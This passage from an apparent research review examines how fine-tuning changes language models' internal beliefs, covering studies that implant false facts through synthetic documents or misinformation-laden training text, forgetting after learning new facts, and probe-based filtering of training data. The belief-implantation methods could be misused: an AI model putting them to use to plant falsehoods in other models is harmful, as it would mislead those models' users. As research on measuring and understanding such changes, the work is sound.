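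This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't internally rejecting the claims, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens to the original model and used it unchanged on the trained ones, so it has the same problem as a frozen probe. The original model was also given answers written by the trained model, because it wouldn't have asserted the false facts itself, and models may reject another model's errors more readily than their own. Even without these problems, the absence of words for falsity wouldn't distinguish a model that took the claim to be true from one that never assessed it.

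### Continued pre-training on misinformation

SDF covers a single invented world, but developers also update models on large collections of new text that may mix true and false claims. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) imitated this with four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 simple facts and gave each a plausible false alternative, such as Marseille as the capital of France. They then trained the models further on news stories, forum posts and other texts that stated one version or the other. The false version appeared in 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the texts.

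They define belief as a preference between the two answers. For a question x with true answer y⁺ and false answer y⁻, they compute

log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x),

which is positive when the model finds the true answer more likely. With 10% false texts, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. With 50% they did so 27% to 33% of the time, and with 90% or more the rate was above 55% at every size. The change tended to come suddenly, after a long period of stable preferences.

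The share of answers that matched neither version stayed at around 25% to 35%. Churina and colleagues take this to mean that false beliefs replaced true ones without making the models less certain. But badly formatted answers can also match neither version, so that share is a poor measure of uncertainty.

They used the logit lens to see where the change occurred. This simpler relative of the Jacobian lens applies the model's final output step directly to an earlier hidden state. The preference for false answers appeared mainly in the last third of the layers. When all the texts were false, the true answer's output score at layer 36 was on average about 7.3 points lower than the false answer's. With 10% false texts, it was on average 3 to 4 points higher in the late layers. Copying hidden states from the original model into the altered one restored up to 56.8% of the correct preferences.

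A reversal in the last layers, which prepare the next token, may mean that the model's output changed while its assessment of the fact in earlier layers did not. Truth probes at each layer could help settle this. The workshop abstract of *Layer of Truth* describes training linear probes before and after the exposure, but the full paper's layer-by-layer results come from the logit lens and copying hidden states.

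Continued training can also damage a model whether or not the texts are true. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) includes models trained on truthful versions of the same kind of material. They answered all 12 main factual questions correctly. But when asked to choose A or B according to which group contained a country's capital, the Llama trained on truthful texts repeated one memorised passage on all 768 prompts. The Llama trained on falsehoods gave 648 invalid answers. Without the truthful model for comparison, those failures would have looked like an effect of misinformation.

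In the same tests, the truthfully trained Gemma gave the correct letter a higher probability than the wrong one in all 192 cases where the prompt supplied the truth. But it wrote a valid, correct answer in only 109 of them.

### Effects on other beliefs

Implanting a belief can also change how a model represents things the training documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that SDF made models more likely to treat fictional and invented things as real, an effect they call reality drift. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents about a fictional AI company whose model had a hidden behaviour, such as promoting animal welfare. The probability Qwen assigned to the statement that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% before training to 55% afterwards.

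They suspected that SDF interferes with what a model learned in post-training. Their alternative, grafting, trains the adapter on the base model and then adds the resulting change in weights, Δ, to the post-trained one:

grafted weights = post-trained weights + Δ.

With grafting, Harry Potter's probability rose to only 25%. A comparison on five ordinary false facts matched grafting with an SDF run stopped at about the same strength of implanted belief (82 out of 100 for grafting and 84 for SDF). The gap between the average probabilities for real and made-up things was 87 points in the original model, 81 after grafting and 60 after SDF. Since the two methods implanted the false facts about equally strongly, a good part of the damage comes from how the model learns them.

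Nutter and colleagues checked the drift with truth probes fitted to the original model. In the models with hidden behaviours, the gap between the probe's average scores for real and made-up things fell from 30.0 points to 9.7 after SDF and 18.6 after grafting. This gap shrank mainly because scores for real things fell, whereas the gap in the models' answers to questions shrank mainly because the models treated made-up things as more credible. After SDF, the probe's average score for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while its average for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%.

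Scores may move towards the middle from both sides because the frozen probe no longer fits the model. Nutter and colleagues therefore tested the probe on simple factual statements unrelated to the documents. In a chat format without a system prompt, its AUROC was 0.978 on the original Qwen, 0.949 after grafting and 0.899 after SDF. The probe still worked, but less well on the models with the most drift, so a poorer fit may explain some of the lost separation.

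A smaller, informal experiment implanted three egregious falsehoods in Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, then refitted the probes. One falsehood was that mathematical results depend on where you are. Before SDF, simple true statements scored 0.88 higher on average than false ones in the 8-billion-parameter model. After SDF, the difference was between 0.67 and 0.78, and refitting the probes didn't restore it. This suggests that the hidden states themselves changed. However, the falsehoods may not have caused the change, because training on a mathematics dataset without them also reduced the difference, to 0.75.

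The same experiment tested whether an implanted belief spreads, using 20 related statements that each false fact should make more likely and 20 unrelated controls. In the smaller model, scores for the related statements rose by 0.05 to 0.27, but the controls also moved. The controls moved less in the larger model. Its scores for the related statements rose by 0.16 for the mathematics claim and fell slightly for the other two, even though the scores for all three implanted claims had risen. A probe can therefore detect a new belief that has had little effect on related beliefs.

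Nutter and colleagues report a frozen-probe result that matters for any claim that fine-tuning improves beliefs. After SDF or grafting, they trained some models further on conversations in which the hidden behaviour did not show. On Qwen, the frozen probe's AUROC for separating real things from fictional and made-up ones then rose to about 0.91, compared with 0.84 in the original model. On Llama it fell slightly, to between 0.82 and 0.83.

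That training was not meant to teach Qwen what exists. In the fine-tuned model's own answers, the gap between real and made-up things was 25 to 30 points smaller than in the original model's, although the ranking can improve even when the gap shrinks. Evidently, a frozen probe's AUROC can rise as a by-product of training on something else.

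## Fine-tuning on true facts the model does or does not already know

A model that learns correct facts it didn't know before can start giving wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Training on true statements therefore may not make a model's beliefs more accurate, even though training on falsehoods can make them less accurate.

### Unfamiliar facts and forgetting

John Schulman suggested in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to answer whether or not it knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by training Google's PaLM 2-M on question sets with different shares of unfamiliar facts. The model gave more wrong answers as that share rose. It learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and the extra errors appeared once it had learned them. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas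 (2026), in *MoRFI*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and it worsened with longer training.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as forgetting. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-1.5B each question in 20 prompts, each with different worked examples. They called a fact known if the model was right every time and unknown if it was never right. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and held back other known facts for testing.

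In the first one or two epochs (passes through the training data), the model learned to give short answers, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. There was no such fall when the training data contained only known facts. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B ended with held-out accuracy of 85% to 86% when trained on the mixed data and 95% to 97% when trained on known facts only.

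To prevent the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a copy. They then trained on the mixed data with the loss

loss on the training answers + λ × divergence from the copy,

where the divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the copy's, and λ, which they set to 1, is the weight of this penalty. They also tried training only the attention weights. The table gives the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

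| Training | Unknown facts in the training data | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Standard, known facts only | none included | 95.8% |

Self-distillation let the model learn nearly all the new facts and limited the drop in held-out accuracy to about 2 points from its peak. Training only the attention weights taught the model the answer format but almost none of the new facts.

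Both methods also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. Held-out factual accuracy was 82.0% before fine-tuning, 79.5% after standard training and 86.0% after training only the attention weights. Since attention-only training had taught the model almost no new facts in the first experiment, the rise to 86.0% probably came from the model learning how to answer, which can raise accuracy without improving its internal beliefs.

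### Why new facts disturb old ones

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether forgetting comes from a habit of answering regardless of knowledge, in which case any unknown fact should cause it, or from limited storage, in which case the number of new facts should matter most. They taught the model which country each made-up place was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, realistic names lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points, while identifiers lowered it by at most 4.

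Names between these extremes had intermediate effects. The table shows how similar each kind of name was to real cities in the original model's last layer, and how much accuracy the model lost after learning 10,000 facts.

| Invented name | Cosine similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
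| Realistic name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each place has a vector k, and one shared matrix converts these vectors into scores for possible answers. Changing the matrix to store a new fact also changes the scores for every old place, in proportion to k_new · k_old. Suppose the vectors for Bergadena and Milan have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.7. If learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena by 1, it also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan by 0.7. If "Italy" had led "Greece" by less than 0.7 for Milan, and the score of "Italy" did not change, the language model will now answer "Greece" for Milan. This explains the order of the results but not their size, since the identifiers had a similarity of 0.45 yet did little damage.

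The model's hidden states for real place names also changed. Kaplan and colleagues measured this drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between a name's hidden states before and after training. Drift reached about 0.05 in the first epoch regardless of what the names being learned looked like, and rose to about 0.11 only when the model learned realistic names by standard training. A drift of 0.05 came with little forgetting, but it is close to the largest that Chopra measured and could still change a frozen probe's scores.

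Kaplan and colleagues measured what the model answered, so these results don't show that it has come to believe that Milan is in Greece. They acknowledge that training may have damaged the model's ability to recall facts without erasing them. A probe on the finished answers "Italy" and "Greece" could help distinguish impaired recall from erased facts.

Training Qwen2.5-1.5B only on facts it knew well also made it worse at recalling held-out facts it knew weakly. It could sometimes produce these weakly known facts, but never as its first choice under the 20 prompts. Accuracy on them started at about 15% to 17% and fell to 4% or 5% after this training, compared with about 14% after training on the mixed data. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising easy recall makes harder recall less likely.

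### Choosing training text with a probe

If unfamiliar facts do harm, developers could use a model's own belief scores to choose what to train it on. Newman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, using biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. They compared training on Wikipedia-based reference documents with training on the model's own writing, and also compared two ways of filtering the text.

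For the biographies, Newman and colleagues used the opening section of each person's Wikipedia page as the reference text and sampled ten biographies from the model. A language model split every text into short claims, such as "Raumer was born in Germany". One filter kept the claims that MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, classified as supported by the person's Wikipedia page. The other kept the claims that a linear probe classified as supported. The probe read the hidden state at layer 15 on the last token of the claim. It was trained on MiniCheck's labels for claims about 250 other people, so those labels reflected whether Wikipedia supported each claim.

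Another language model merged the remaining claims into a paragraph. If no claims remained, the text was a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" the person. Newman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these texts with LoRA and had it write about each of 932 new people. They then used MiniCheck to measure the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

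| Training text | Filter | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Reference | None needed | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Reference | Probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own | Random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own | Documents | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own | Probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The probe filter gave the best result even though Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of the claims it kept. By definition, the document filter kept only claims that Wikipedia supported. The fine-tuned models refused at similar rates, so refusals explain little of the difference between the filters.

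Answer length could also have affected the comparison, because the probe usually rejected more claims than MiniCheck did. To control for this, Newman and colleagues kept the same number of claims in every version of a training text, using the smallest number that any combination of source and filter allowed. This makes the two filters easier to compare, but it put the reference text at a disadvantage, because that text kept its first few claims while the filtered versions kept their highest-scoring ones. The gap between 54.9% and 69.5% therefore reflects both the source of the text and how the claims were selected.

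Much of the improvement had little to do with picking true claims. The random filter kept the same number of claims as the other filters, regardless of truth, and Mistral still improved from 29.6% to 53.4%, mostly by writing much less and refusing more often. The random version also benefited indirectly from the other filters, because they determined how many claims each text kept.

Some of the probe's advantage over the document filter may come from accepting vaguer claims. When the two filters disagreed, the claims the probe accepted were shorter. In Mistral's biographies, they averaged 5.8 words, compared with 7.0 for those MiniCheck accepted. For example, only the probe accepted "Von Raumer died", and only the document filter accepted "He was made a professor at the University of Halle". A model trained on vague claims can learn to make statements that are hard to get wrong. One biography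 from the best Mistral model reads, in full, "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work."

Results on TriviaQA, where a vague answer gets no credit, are consistent with this. Mistral's accuracy was 71.0% with the probe filter and 72.9% with the document filter, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Training on TriviaQA's reference answers lowered Mistral's accuracy from 68.3% to 44.2%, even though those answers are correct.

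The probe filter did better than the document filter on the model's own text for all three models and all three long-form tasks, though by only 0.1 points for Llama-2's plot summaries. The benefits of fine-tuning also carried over between tasks. After training on probe-filtered plot summaries, 68.6% of the claims in Mistral's biographies had support. It learned almost nothing about the people in the test from the plots, so it had probably learned to write more cautiously.

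Newman and colleagues conclude that a model's own beliefs are a powerful signal for factuality. Their experiment shows that probe scores are useful for choosing training data. But they report no probe results for the fine-tuned models, so we can't tell from it whether fine-tuning made the scores more accurate.

Answers can become more accurate while the probe appears to get worse. Suppose a model writes ten claims, and the probe gives the four true ones a score of 0.9, four of the false ones 0.1, and the other two false ones 0.9. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.83. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to leave out the claims that score 0.1. The share of true claims rises from 40% to 67%, but the AUROC on the remaining six falls to 0.5, even though no claim's score has changed. Researchers would have to score the same ten claims before and after fine-tuning to find out whether the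 model's beliefs had changed.

### Facts the model recognises but no longer produces

A fall in answer accuracy can be equally misleading. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions with explanations. The share of its TriviaQA answers that exactly matched an accepted answer fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, but its accuracy on non-medical multiple-choice questions rose from 64.8% to 65.5%.

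Those tests covered different facts, so Chen and colleagues also turned a set of TriviaQA questions into multiple-choice questions. Exact matches fell from 63.1% to 43.8% on the original versions, but accuracy hardly changed on the multiple-choice versions. The first token of the correct answer also stayed near the top of the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

Chen and colleagues then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the medical training but not after it. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer was in the wrong format or too long. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered correct answers to 90.0% of the 300. They call the general problem "factual access failure", but many of these cases are milder, because the model produced the fact and then kept writing.

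If fine-tuning changed only how the model phrases its answers, its accuracy will fall but its scores for a fixed set of short answers should stay about the same. A refitted probe could still appear worse if researchers label the model's new answers by exact match, because correct but wordy answers would then count as wrong in both training and testing the probe.

Fine-tuning didn't preserve recognition of correct answers in every test. Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA, measured by how much probability it gave to the true options, fell from 64.8 to 49.0 after the same medical training. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than open ones, since a weak preference for the right option is enough to answer correctly. Chen and colleagues didn't examine hidden states, so their tests can't show whether the model's internal assessment of the answers had weakened.

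Formatting is a less likely explanation for the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues found, because they trained and tested the model on short answers. Even so, some of the lost facts may still be in the model. Dimakopoulos and colleagues restored some of the lost accuracy in models trained only on unknown facts by steering them along single features from a sparse autoencoder. The same model, when trained on known facts instead, also got between 72% and 87% of the recovered facts right. Some overlap is expected because the same questions are easy for both versions, but steering adds no information about particular places or people, so the recovered facts must already have been in the model in some form.

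### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated learning from retrieval experimentally. It trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on the capitals of 1,000 fictional countries. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and lines such as "Capital of A: B." Both copies were then trained identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. The table shows how often each copy produced the new capitals.

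| Prompt | First trained on statements only | First trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Judging by the first row and by the probability they assigned to the correct answer after a statement, the two copies had learned the new facts about equally well. So the difference in the next two rows must come from the first stage, before either copy had seen these facts. Training on the statements four times as long didn't help the first copy with the list form, "- Capital of X:". But the last two rows show that practising several forms had a limited benefit.

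Even when the examples in the first stage are false, a model can learn from them how to retrieve true facts. When Jang and colleagues gave every country another country's capital in that stage, the model later produced the new capitals in 68% of cases, averaged over the second and third prompts in the table. The copy that had seen only statements did so in 1% of cases.

Much of the difference depended on the hidden state just before the answer. In the copy trained only on statements, replacing this state in the list prompt with the one from "The capital of X is" raised accuracy from 0.0% to 96.3%. Putting the list prompt's state into "The capital of X is" lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. The replacement state can't have raised accuracy by supplying the capital, because a state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), as did one from a prompt about a currency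 (94.6%).

Changing this state during training also affected later retrieval. Jang and colleagues trained the model on the same statements while shifting the state towards the one that another form of request produces, then tested it without any shift. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after training with a random shift.

These results show how answer accuracy could rise without belief scores improving. Jang and colleagues changed the model's internal state before the answer, while a belief score depends on the state after it. If the two copies of Pythia store the facts equally well, a probe on finished statements should rank true capitals above false ones about equally well in both. Researchers who looked only at answers to the list prompt would see a 98-point gap and might conclude that one copy stored far more facts.

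Jang and colleagues didn't fit such a probe. Its scores could also depend on the prompt, as Poulis and colleagues found for truth directions. A low score after "- Capital of X:" might mean only that the probe doesn't work with that prompt, so researchers would need to compare scores across several prompt formats.

The gap may not be the same size for larger models or natural text. Qwen2.5-1.5B already succeeded on the list form in 60.3% of cases without any practice in other forms. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained on many kinds of request, may gain less from such practice.

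### Latent knowledge and the speed of learning

A model can know a fact to varying degrees, and the degree affects how quickly fine-tuning can teach it the fact. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their official codes, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the code if at least one answer was correct.

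The model's usual answer was correct for 2.8% of the terms before training and 71.9% after 20 epochs. The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn codes it had latent knowledge of and 11.4 epochs to learn other codes. Codes that had appeared in at least 10% of the samples took 1.0 epoch. After adjusting for how common the terms and codes were in medical sources, latent knowledge multiplied the rate of learning by about 2.7, averaged over the training period.

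The training method partly explains this. A correct code that turns up once in 50 samples probably already has a probability of around 2%. Training raises that probability until the code becomes the model's most likely output, and a code that starts at 2% is closer to that point than one that starts near zero. Researchers can find this kind of latent knowledge by sampling enough of the model's outputs. It differs from the hidden knowledge that probes found in answers the model almost never generated.

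Training occasionally helped with codes that were not in the training data. In a second experiment, with codes for genes' functions and locations, the model went from wrong to right on 22 of 379 untrained terms (5.8%) at some point, mostly terms for which it had latent knowledge. Of the 43 codes the model had known at the start, it got 24 wrong at least once during training, and this risk was about 90% lower for codes in the training data. Latent knowledge did not clearly protect against these errors, but 43 codes are too few to rule out an effect.

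Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did not use a probe, but their design would suit one. Researchers could test whether a probe on the original model already ranks the correct code above wrong ones for terms the model later learns quickly. If it does, fine-tuning may have made existing information easier to produce. If the probe ranks the correct code higher only after training, and does so for codes not in the training data, that would be better evidence that the model's internal beliefs had become more accurate.
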